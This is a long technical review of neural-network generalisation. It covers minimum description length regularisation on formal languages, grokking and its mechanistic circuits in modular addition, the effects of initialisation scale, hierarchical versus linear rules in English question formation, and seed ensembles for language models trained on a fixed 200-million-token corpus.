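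*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off on 500 strings of aⁿbⁿ. The one-unit counter takes 139 bits, and the data take another 1,532. A network selected for its training loss alone reduced the data to 1,488 bits, a saving of 44, but took 430 bits itself, 291 more than the counter. The counter also stays the same size however long the strings become, while a list of memorised lengths has to grow.

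MDL favours the counter only when the sample is large enough. A network that gives equal probability to a, b and the end marker needs about 12.2 bits per string, against 2.9 for the counter. It therefore takes about 15 strings for this saving to offset the 139 bits needed to encode the counter itself. With only three strings, the equal-probability network would have the shorter total description.

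A short description that fits the data can also be expected to predict well, because there are few short descriptions. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so at most 1,024 can have one of 10 bits or fewer. If each wrong predictor had an even chance of fitting any given example, the chance that any of them would fit all 30 of a set of independent examples would be about one in a million.

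MDL reverses the ranking of the LSTMs. The golden network scores 3,920 bits and the best trained one 5,880, and nearly all of the difference comes from the weights. The golden network was also the lowest point in the region that Lan, Chemla and Katzir plotted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they explored only two random directions in a space of 108 parameters, and a random shift turns nearly every simple fraction in the weights into a long one, so a wrong network with simple weights would probably have looked like a minimum too.

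### Searching without gradients

Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective directly, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 lengthens its encoding from 13 bits to 51. Lan, Geyer and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. They began with 125,000 random networks without hidden units, split into 250 groups. Each step drew two networks from a group at random, deleted the one with the worse MDL score, and replaced it with an altered copy of the other. An alteration could add or remove a unit or a connection, change a weight, or change the function a unit computes. The groups occasionally exchanged a few networks. Over 25,000 generations, the search scored about three billion networks.

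They also ran the same search on aⁿbⁿ with other objectives, so that only the objective differed:

| Quantity minimised | Hidden units | Training loss (bits per symbol) | Test loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network bits only | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Data bits only | 126 | 0.373 | infinite |
| Data bits + L1 | 6 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
| Data bits + L2 | 6 | 0.375 | infinite |
| Data bits + network bits (MDL) | 1 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

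The MDL network reached the lowest possible test loss. This loss is below the training loss because the test strings are much longer, so a larger share of their symbols is predictable. The network's result is better evidence for MDL than the plot around the golden LSTM, because the search found the counter without being given it.

The search did not always succeed. In a language with two kinds of brackets, a network has to track which kind was opened last, so it needs a stack, not just a counter. The researchers built such a network by hand, with an MDL score of 147,804 bits, but the search stopped at a different network with a higher score of 148,497. This is an optimisation failure, though with a different objective. They suggest that a partial stack may be useless, in which case small improvements would never lead to a complete one.

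### Starting from the correct network

Abudy and colleagues put a correct ("golden") network into the starting population of a genetic search, so the search did not have to find one. The search could change both weights and structure. They covered six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, brackets of one kind, brackets of two kinds, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". The table shows how far the selected network's test loss was above the theoretical minimum.

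| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The test sets are finite, so a network can score slightly below the minimum. The searches without a penalty still had a cap on network size.)

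MDL came closest in every language, but the sizes of the larger gaps are partly arbitrary. Most of the networks with those gaps assigned zero probability to a symbol that then occurred, so their true test loss was infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰ to get a finite number. Using 10⁻²⁰ instead would have doubled the loss from each such error.

When the search could change only the weights, every objective stayed within 0.2% of the minimum on aⁿbⁿ, so the damage on that language came mostly from added structure. On toy English, the gaps were still 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2, compared with 0.8% for MDL.

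MDL did not always keep the correct network either, because it can favor a wrong one when the corpus is small. With two kinds of brackets and freedom to change the structure, it replaced a correct network of 579 bits with a slightly wrong one of 327 bits. The smaller network needed only 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, so its total was lower. If those extra bits grew in proportion to the data, the correct network would have the lower total after about 14,000 strings. This fits the earlier study, where the hand-built stack had the better score on 20,000.

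Abudy and colleagues also trained golden networks by gradient descent on the three languages where this was possible. With the plain loss, the test gap grew from 0.1% to 0.2% on aⁿbⁿ, from 0.0% to 0.1% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and from 0.8% to 1.0% on single brackets. The drift is in the predicted direction but very small. After training on aⁿbⁿ, the network encoded the training data in 1,529.5 bits, compared with 1,529.4 for the MDL network, so a slight adjustment of the stopping probability might account for all of the drift.

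L1 and L2 did more harm, with gaps of up to 5.0% on single brackets. But the training loss also rose in five of those six runs, which overfitting would not explain. At full strength, the penalties were probably pulling the weights away from useful values.

The bracket counters that El-Naggar and colleagues trained from correct weights drifted more seriously. The networks made no mistakes before training, but in one set of ten runs, the trained networks made their first mistake after an average of 844 symbols in strings of 1,000.

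### Does the argument carry over to language models?

The location of the minimum matters less if training never reaches it. Abudy and colleagues accept that gradient descent often stops short of the training optimum, and suggest that this may be why it generalises at all. They regard stopping short as a poor substitute for the right objective. It may still be good enough in practice, since the path training takes can matter as much as where the minima are, as it did for the image classifiers that had first memorised random labels.

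Gradient descent can also learn an exact rule without MDL. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent networks that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid. Some networks learned to add 5,000-digit binary numbers from 25 step-by-step examples with numbers of at most three digits. The researchers also constructed wrong procedures that match every possible example of the training length but stop too early on longer numbers. The larger networks were big enough to implement these procedures, but training mostly avoided them, which suggests a helpful inductive bias.

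Their task was easier because the examples showed every intermediate step and each step had one right answer, so a correct network could also have the lowest training loss. In aⁿbⁿ, the number of a's is random, which gives the copying network its advantage.

A better objective may not be enough by itself, because the optimiser can miss solutions that score much better than the one it reaches. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, devised a version of description length that gradient descent can minimise, and tested it on transformers that had to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. A solution set by hand took about 870 bits and was right on all the longer test strings. Training from random weights fitted the training set but ended at 2.8 million bits, with 60.4% accuracy on longer strings, barely better than the 56.4%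 from training on the plain loss.

The genetic search would be hard to use on language models because it takes much more compute than gradient descent. Each run by Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while their gradient descent runs finished on a personal computer in under an hour. The golden LSTM has only 108 parameters, and even a small language model has millions.

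Nobody knows the correct network for English or the lowest possible loss on it, so researchers cannot start from the right answer and check whether training moves away from it. L2 fails on exact counting, but that does not settle whether weight decay helps on natural text, where a model mainly needs good probabilities.

Researchers can estimate description length in large models without encoding every weight. In prequential coding, a model predicts each new piece of data before training on it, and the losses add up to a total code length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the part of this total due to learning is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. Researchers can use this bound to compare models, but not to find the one with the shortest description.

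## Tasks that can be solved by a rule or by memory

Training on aⁿbⁿ ended close to the correct rule, but not exactly at it. In other artificial tasks, two very different solutions fit the training data equally well. In modular addition, a network can memorise the answers or learn to add. In English question formation, it can learn the correct rule or an incorrect one. Researchers find out which solution a network has learned by testing it on examples where the two give different answers.

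### Memory first, the rule much later

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such sums. A network that trains on some of them can memorise their answers or learn the rule, which also gives the answers to the rest. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 60 comes after 59.

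In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for addition, division and other operations. In their best-known run, they trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved for 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by about step 1,000,000. They named this late generalisation "grokking".

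The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again. The network was overfitting during that time, and early stopping would have ended the run long before the network learned to divide.

Networks take longer to learn the rule when they have less training data. For networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, each further cut of 1% in the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would multiply the time by between 5 and 8. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training examples, as the image classifiers memorised random labels, and never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

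### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 after grokking. They trained it on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and used all of them in every step, so each epoch was one step. Test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding of a, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, contains the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention mechanism and the layer after it combine the two numbers using a standard identity:

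cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

They use the matching identity for the sine. The output layer then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Wrapping round needs no extra step because 113 steps along the circle lead back to the start.

A single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. For 60 + 70, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 at frequency 14, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 would score only 1.4.

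To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance. Keeping only those frequencies lowered the test loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful noise.

They could then follow the circuit through training. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 epochs, without using the five frequencies. The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. The test loss stayed high during this period, but deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage to the predictions on the training sums. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The network had therefore been building the rule for about 8,000 epochs before the seemingly sudden jump in test accuracy.

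Four other seeds learned the same method with different frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced a circuit nicknamed "Pizza", while the one described here is called "Clock". Networks can evidently reach the same answers with quite different parameters, so two seeds whose parameters differ may still have generalised in the same way.

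### Weight decay and the share of the table

The network has enough room to memorize the answers to its training sums, so lack of space does not force it to learn the rule. It has roughly 226,000 parameters, so even at 2 bits per parameter it could store about 450,000 bits. The answers take up only 26,000 bits, at 6.8 bits each.

Weight decay is the more likely reason. Memorising each additional sum takes extra weight, while the circuit handles every sum with the same weights. Once both can fit the training data, shrinking the parameters favours the circuit, much as minimum description length favoured the one-unit counter. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not grok without regularisation, and the circuit apparently did not form. Dropout could replace weight decay, but grokking seemed to take much longer.

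The balance also depends on how much of the table is in the training set. With 10 or 20% of the sums, the network did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more the training and test losses fell together.

Changing the modulus while keeping the share at 30% had a similar effect. With a modulus of 53, the network had only about 840 training sums and kept its memorised answers until the researchers made weight decay five times stronger. With a modulus of 401, the network had about 48,000 and learned the rule immediately. However, the number of sums does not fully explain the results. At modulus 401, networks trained on 10% of the table overfitted and never recovered, despite having about 16,000 sums, four times as many as in the main experiment.

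Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, which qualifies the claim that grokking requires regularisation. That run was 25 times as long, and they usually trained on small random batches, which add noise to each step. They found that this noise helped networks generalise, so it may have acted as a weak regulariser. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as much data as with most other methods they tried.

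Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found large differences between seeds in when, or whether, a network generalised. They trained a two-layer network without attention on 20% of the sums modulo 97. All five seeds fitted the training sums within 2,000 steps. Three generalised 20,000 to 32,000 steps later, and a fourth generalised 210,000 steps later. The fifth ended in an overfitted solution, with almost perfect training accuracy but no generalisation by the end of training at step 400,000.

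Four-layer networks with the same settings failed in all five runs, but these were optimisation failures. Manir and Rupa report no step at which these networks had fitted the training sums, and suggest that weight decay was too strong for them to do so. Elsewhere they say the networks failed because they could not escape a memorised solution, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Four-layer networks learned the rule in all five runs with twice the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay.

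In one of their two-layer runs, test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% until the network grokked. That is well above chance, which is about 1% with 97 possible answers, although they describe it as near chance. The likely reason is that the network begins by adding the two numbers' embeddings, an inductive bias that builds in part of the rule, namely that order doesn't matter. The network cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3, so once it has memorised a sum it also gets the reversed sum right, and about 20% of the test sums are reversals of training sums.

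### How the starting weights affect the choice

Weight decay matters less if the weights are small to begin with. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied this in *Omnigrok* by holding the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, at a series of values and minimising the training loss at each. The training loss was high for small norms and close to zero above a certain value. The test loss was lowest near a middle value and rose on both sides, so a network with a large norm could fit the training data almost perfectly and still predict the test data badly.

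A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby overfitted solution. The training loss then gives it almost no reason to move, and it is left to weight decay to shrink the norm. If w₀ is the starting norm, w_c the norm at which the network generalises and γ the strength of weight decay, this takes a time of about

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. On modular addition, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

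Liu and colleagues also created grokking where it does not normally occur. They trained an LSTM to label film reviews as positive or negative, using only 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times the usual size. It overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalise only after about 1,000. With normal starting weights, the delay disappeared. They also nearly eliminated grokking in modular addition by holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training.

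The formula is too simple for modular addition, though. In Nanda and colleagues' setup, weight decay alone would halve the norm in about 700 steps, but generalisation took about 10,000. Liu and colleagues offer a fuller explanation, based on a simpler addition task. While the embeddings are disorderly, the network needs large weights to fit the training sums. Weight decay reduces the norm until the training loss begins to rise, and the gradient of the loss then nearly cancels the decay. The weights can shrink further only as the embeddings become more orderly, which happens slowly and accounts for much of the delay.

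Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, designed a task in which memory and reasoning give different answers to the same question. Each input is a number x followed by two symbols, each standing for +5, +1, −2 or −8. The network should apply the two operations to x in order. For the pair −2 then −8, the training data gave x − 6 instead of the correct x − 10. The researchers left the reverse pair, −8 then −2, out of training.

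| Starting weights | Answer to the missing pair | What the network seems to have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small | x − 10 | Four separate operations |
| Larger | x − 6 | One answer for each pair, ignoring order |
| Very large, in deep networks | Unreliable | Individual training examples |

In the last case, the networks also did badly on new numbers with pairs they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a network with small weights has to build up its capacity during training, so it tends to find the solution that requires the least capacity, and there are only four operations, compared with ten pairs if order is ignored. The result also held in a version of GPT-2, an early language model. But for each starting scale they tried nine learning rates and kept the best score for each answer, so the scores show what is possible with at least one of those rates more than how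 a typical run performs.

The effect of the starting scale also depends on the optimiser. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the starting weights in image classifiers trained on CIFAR10. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy was 85.0% for the smallest starting weights and 58.6% for the largest, although training accuracy always exceeded 99.5%. This drop is about as large as the one caused by memorising random labels first, and training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 did not reverse it.

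With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the gap shrank from about 26 points to 4. It disappeared under a well-tuned standard recipe with momentum, weight decay and augmentation. Language models are normally trained with optimisers like Adam, so their starting scale may affect the final model less than these results for plain gradient descent suggest. It may still have some effect, since Zhang and colleagues found that the scale mattered even with Adam and weight decay.

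### Two rules for forming a question

English turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "do" or "don't", to the front. Simple sentences are consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary or moving the one in the main clause. The rules give different results when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary, because that auxiliary comes before the main clause's.

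| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main-clause auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak who does fly. | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? |
| Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

The first rule is linear, since it depends only on word order, and the second is hierarchical, since it depends on how clauses fit inside one another. Noam Chomsky argued that children learn the hierarchical rule even though they rarely hear sentences like the second example sentence, and concluded that they must have an innate bias towards it.

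In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested whether recurrent networks have such a bias. Every question in their training set fitted both rules. The networks also learned to copy statements unchanged, and these statements, unlike the questions, included relative clauses on the subject. The score was the share of test sentences, chosen so that the two rules give different questions, for which the network began its question with the main-clause auxiliary. Almost every output began with one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near 0 indicates the linear rule and a score near 1 the hierarchical one. The table gives the median over 100 seeds.

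| Recurrent network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Unlike position-based attention, content-based attention depends on the words it selects. Switching from one to the other reversed the GRU's preference, even though neither has an obvious connection with grammar.

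The LSTM's strong preference for the linear rule may come from its ability to count, which was an advantage on aⁿbⁿ. Counting words helps a network track their positions. When McCoy and colleagues limited the range of the LSTM's memory cells, which makes counting harder, its median score with attention by position rose from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the equivalent limit from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54.

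Scores also varied with the random seed. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 0.17 to 0.90 on the separating sentences, although the median network got every ordinary test sentence right. The networks had learned the task they were trained on and differed only in how they generalised to sentences it did not cover.

McCoy and colleagues added a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. In "my zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule gives "smiles", which agrees with the subject, and the linear rule gives "smile", which agrees with the nearest noun. The only networks that tended to follow the hierarchical rule on both tasks had the correct syntax tree of each sentence built into their structure. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do may require such a structure, at least when learning from text alone.

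### Longer training and a change of data

Ordinary transformers can learn the hierarchical rule without a built-in tree if they train long enough. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers on the same two tasks for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each depth. If training stopped when accuracy on ordinary validation sentences levelled off, models at the best depth averaged below 40% on the separating questions and below 50% on the tense task. By the end of training, they averaged close to 90% and 80%.

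Earlier studies had stopped training at that point and concluded that transformers could not learn the rule. Early stopping is riskier here than in modular addition because the validation questions fit both rules, so performance on them does not show that the model has more to learn. In modular addition, the validation data came from the part of the table that the network had failed to learn.

Depth also affected whether networks learned the hierarchical rule. Most seeds learned it at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. Larger weights did not explain the difference, since the weight norm grew at every depth. The best networks were those with the most tree-like internal calculations.

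Murty and colleagues call the late change "structural grokking" and describe it as a shift from memorisation to generalisation. That description is a little misleading, because the networks could already handle new sentences of the familiar kind. They had probably moved from one rule to another.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that which rule the networks learned depended on the sentences they only had to copy. The researchers trained 50 networks, each with a different random seed, on each version of the data and kept the questions the same. When the copied sentences had no relative clauses attached to the subject, or there was nothing to copy, all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When every copied sentence had such a clause, most networks learned it.

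A relative clause that modifies the subject separates it from its verb. In "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network has to connect "unicorn" with "does move" across another verb. Because relative clauses vary in length, the network can't do this reliably by looking back a fixed number of words, but it can with a representation of the sentence's structure. Once it has learned such a representation for copying sentences, it can apparently also use it to form questions.

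Mixing the two kinds of copied sentence made the outcome depend on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and finally scored either 0% or 100% on the separating sentences. Others kept switching between the rules until training ended. The average score could therefore be 50% even if hardly any of the networks scored close to 50%.

Training loss and accuracy on ordinary sentences were nearly the same for every seed, so optimisation failure does not explain these results. Qin and colleagues suggest that competition between the two kinds of sentence also explains structural grokking, because networks trained on only one kind adopted a rule without a long delay.

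The variety of sentence structures affected whether the networks learned a general rule at all. The researchers kept the number of copied sentences at 50,000, all with a clause on the subject, and varied how many different syntax trees they used:

- With fewer than 5 trees, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to the structures they had seen but not to new ones.
- With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable.
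- With 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule.

This suggests that adding more sentences of the same few types to a small corpus may not help much. However, these sentences came from a simple grammar with a 72-word vocabulary, and even a small natural corpus has far more than 50 kinds of sentence structure. In a natural corpus, the problem is more likely to be that the structures that show which of two rules is correct are rare.

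### Seeds in ordinary language models

Training on natural text can also fail because of the random seed, as it did in three of Oskin's eight runs. These were optimisation failures that could be detected from the loss alone. The failed runs also scored 0.15 to 0.21 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for the other five. Their early layers represented the text with much less variety, scoring 30 to 46 on one measure, compared with 98 to 107 for the others.

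The five successful runs were within 0.03 nats of one another, and the worst failure was 0.73 nats above the best run. This gives a rough idea of how large a difference between two single runs must be to mean much. Houghton and colleagues found a gap of 0.06 nats between their middle and largest models, which is only about twice the spread among the successful runs here.

A similar loss does not mean similar predictions. Suppose "all" and "the" each follow a phrase half of the time. One model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both have an average loss of 0.92 nats, but they disagree about which word is more likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures such disagreement:

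D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for each token. In this example D is 0.83 nats, and it would be zero if p and q were equal.

Fehlauer and colleagues measured this divergence in PolyPythias, a collection of Pythia models with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared five of the runs at each size and found four phases:

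| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | Very little, with predictions still close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Finer use of the context |

The loss fell throughout, even while the models were diverging. Word frequencies are the same for every seed, but there are many ways to begin using context, and each run seems to have started with a different one. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found that Pythia models also improved abruptly around steps 1,000 and 2,000 at using context to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. By step 2,000 the models had seen 4.2 billion tokens, far more than a small corpus contains, although a model that repeats a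 small corpus can take as many steps.

Training runs with different seeds converged again faster in larger models. In the smallest models, the runs ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs ended close together on common words and on function words such as "the", but further apart on rare words than they had started.

These are different generalisations, since the loss kept falling, but the difference is less clear-cut than a choice between two grammatical rules. The models differ slightly in many predictions, and Fehlauer and colleagues did not test whether any of those differences reflect a different rule. They also used a small sample of 4,662 tokens. More words are rare in a small corpus, so models trained from different seeds would probably differ more, which is one reason to average the predictions of several models.

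## Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computing

Training several models and averaging their predictions takes several times as much computing, which matters little if text is scarcer than computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the computing used to train language models grows fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year. They asked how low the validation loss can go when the corpus is fixed and computing is unlimited.

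The training corpus was 200 million tokens of web text, with another 4 million for validation. The transformers trained on it had 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Chinchilla's common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, would allow only 10 million parameters for this corpus, and the largest model had 140 times as many. At a rough estimate of 3.6 bits of storage per parameter, even the 300-million-parameter model could store about the whole corpus.

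A comparison between model sizes is fair only if each size gets its own best settings. The researchers started each search from a guess and changed one setting at a time, for example by doubling or halving the number of epochs. They kept any change that lowered the validation loss and stopped when no single change did.

### Ordinary weight decay fails in large models

At first they tuned only the learning rate and the number of epochs, and left weight decay at its usual value of 0.1. With these settings, larger models helped very little. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the validation loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion model did worse than the 600-million one. The best loss was about 3.75.

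The cause was probably overfitting. When every model made four passes over the data, larger models had steadily lower training loss but higher validation loss. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model was also oddly proportioned, with 16 layers where the 600-million model had 24, because the researchers had used a software preset. In a later version of the paper, Kim and colleagues added models of 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters with better proportions. Large enough models still overfitted with ordinary weight decay.

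The researchers then tuned weight decay for each size as well:

| Parameters | Best epochs with weight decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best epochs with that weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

When the researchers tuned weight decay separately for each model size, the loss fell at every increase in size, and each model could make twice as many passes over the data as before until further passes did harm. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 32 times the usual value. When the researchers used 0.8 for all four models, because it was best for the smallest, the loss no longer fell steadily with size.

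A short calculation suggests why a weight decay of 0.1 was too weak. Their optimiser, AdamW, multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. In the 1.4-billion run with λ = 0.1, η peaked at 0.0003, so weight decay alone would need about 23,000 steps to halve a parameter, but the run lasted only about 3,200. With λ = 3.2 and η = 0.001, halving takes about 220 steps. An epoch took about 800 steps, so at that rate whatever the network stores from one passage shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size before the passage is repeated, unless other passages change the parameters in the same direction.

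The learning rate falls to zero by the end of a run, so this forgetting gradually stops. The loss curves are consistent with this. With strong weight decay, both losses fell much more slowly at the start than with weak decay and were still higher halfway through the run, but they dropped quickly near the end and finished lower.

Kim and colleagues note that their result agrees with theory for simpler regression models, in which the double-descent peak disappears if regularisation is tuned for each model size. So when a large model does worse than a smaller one, as the largest of Houghton and colleagues' three models did, it may need stronger regularisation rather than fewer parameters.

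### A formula for the loss of one model

With tuned weight decay, the four losses lie close to the curve

L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For a 300-million model, N^1.02 is 0.293, so the formula gives 0.17 + 3.43 = 3.60. The measured loss was about 3.58, and rounding in the published constants could explain the difference. For the 1.4-billion model the formula gives 0.035 + 3.43, or about 3.47.

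The exponent of 1.02 means that doubling the model's size roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on size. (The Chinchilla study, which used fresh text, found an exponent of 0.34, so doubling removed only about a fifth.) That part is already small at 1.4 billion parameters, so a model ten times larger would lower the loss by only another 0.03 nats, and an infinitely large one would still have a loss of 3.43.

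That limit is extrapolated from four points using a curve with three fitted constants, so a close fit is only weak evidence that the curve is right. Kim and colleagues ran a better test by using the curve to predict the losses of new models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, and the predictions were off by only 0.005 and 0.008. This supports the flattening more than the exact limit, because the curve predicts a drop of only 0.02 between 1.4 and 3.2 billion parameters. Refitting the curve with other seeds moved the limit by up to 0.02.

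### Averaging the predictions of several models

Another way to use more computing is to train an ensemble of K models that differ only in their random seeds. The ensemble averages the models' logits, their raw scores for each possible next token, and converts the averages to probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

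In the earlier example, one model gave "all" and "the" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gave them 0.2 and 0.8. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for each word, which rescales to 0.5. Each model has an average loss of 0.92 nats, but the ensemble has a loss of 0.69.

This is an instance of a general rule. At any position in the text,

ensemble loss = average loss of the members + ln Z

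where Z is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling. Z is 1 if the members agree exactly and less than 1 otherwise, so ln Z is never positive. In the example, Z is 0.8 and ln Z is −0.22. An ensemble can therefore never do worse than its members do on average, and the size of the gain depends only on how much they disagree.

Kim and colleagues averaged 300-million-parameter models, each trained with the settings that were best for a single model. Averaging three models gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As the number of models, K, increased, the loss approached an estimated limit of 3.34, and the gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K.

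The limit for ensembles of 150-million-parameter models was worse than 3.43, so the researchers also increased the size of the members. For each of the four sizes, they estimated the limit as the number of members, K, goes to infinity. They then fitted a second curve to those four limits and extrapolated it to infinitely large members, which gave 3.17.

### Why slightly overfitted members work better

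The settings that suit one model do not suit a large ensemble. In nearly every case the researchers tried, the best ensembles came from members trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. (The exception was the 1.4-billion model on 200 million tokens, the one with the most parameters per token, which still needed its full weight decay.)

For the 300-million model, the change raised the loss of a single member from about 3.57 to 3.71 but lowered the limit for the ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. By the rule above, both can happen because the members became 0.14 nats worse on average, while the gain from their disagreement grew from 0.23 to 0.44. If the gain approaches its limit in proportion to 1/K, the two kinds of ensemble have equal loss at about three members, so allowing some overfitting helps only in larger ensembles.

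### What one run misses

Runs with different seeds reached almost the same loss, with a standard deviation of only 0.008 nats across five 300-million-parameter models. Their predictions must have differed, though, because averaging predictions across runs lowered the loss. Eight of the slightly overfitted models had losses of about 3.71 nats each, but their averaged predictions had a loss of 3.32, so at least 0.39 nats of each model's loss came from randomness in its own training run.

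An ensemble removes the variance due to the seed but not the variance due to the corpus, because all its members are trained on the same 200 million tokens and learn whatever is unusual about them. The variance due to the corpus is probably much larger. The researchers' curves for growing corpora level off at a loss between 1.89 and 1.96, far below 3.17, although those values are extrapolated very far.

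Averaging the models' parameters instead of their predictions lowered scores on multiple-choice tests to about 35%, close to guessing, so the point midway between two good solutions was a bad one. The gain from averaging predictions shows that the models also behaved differently, which networks with different parameters don't always do.

The researchers also continued training Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Averaging the parameters of eight runs worked slightly better than averaging their predictions, with 41.3% against 40.6% on three mathematics tests. Presumably the runs, which all started from the same model, stayed close enough together for the average of their parameters to be good too. Strong weight decay did not help in this setting, so the advice to raise it applies to training from scratch.

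### The "multi-view" explanation

Kim and colleagues favour an explanation from a theoretical paper by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023). Several features may each be enough to classify most examples, though using all of them works best. Once a network has learned one such feature, it fits nearly all of its training data, which leaves little training signal for learning the others. Networks trained from different seeds may learn different features, so an ensemble covers more of them.

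In "So long and thanks for all the fish", for instance, either "So long" or "thanks for all the" would be enough to predict "fish" in the training text. A network that relied on only one of them would fail to predict "fish" in a new text that contained only the other.

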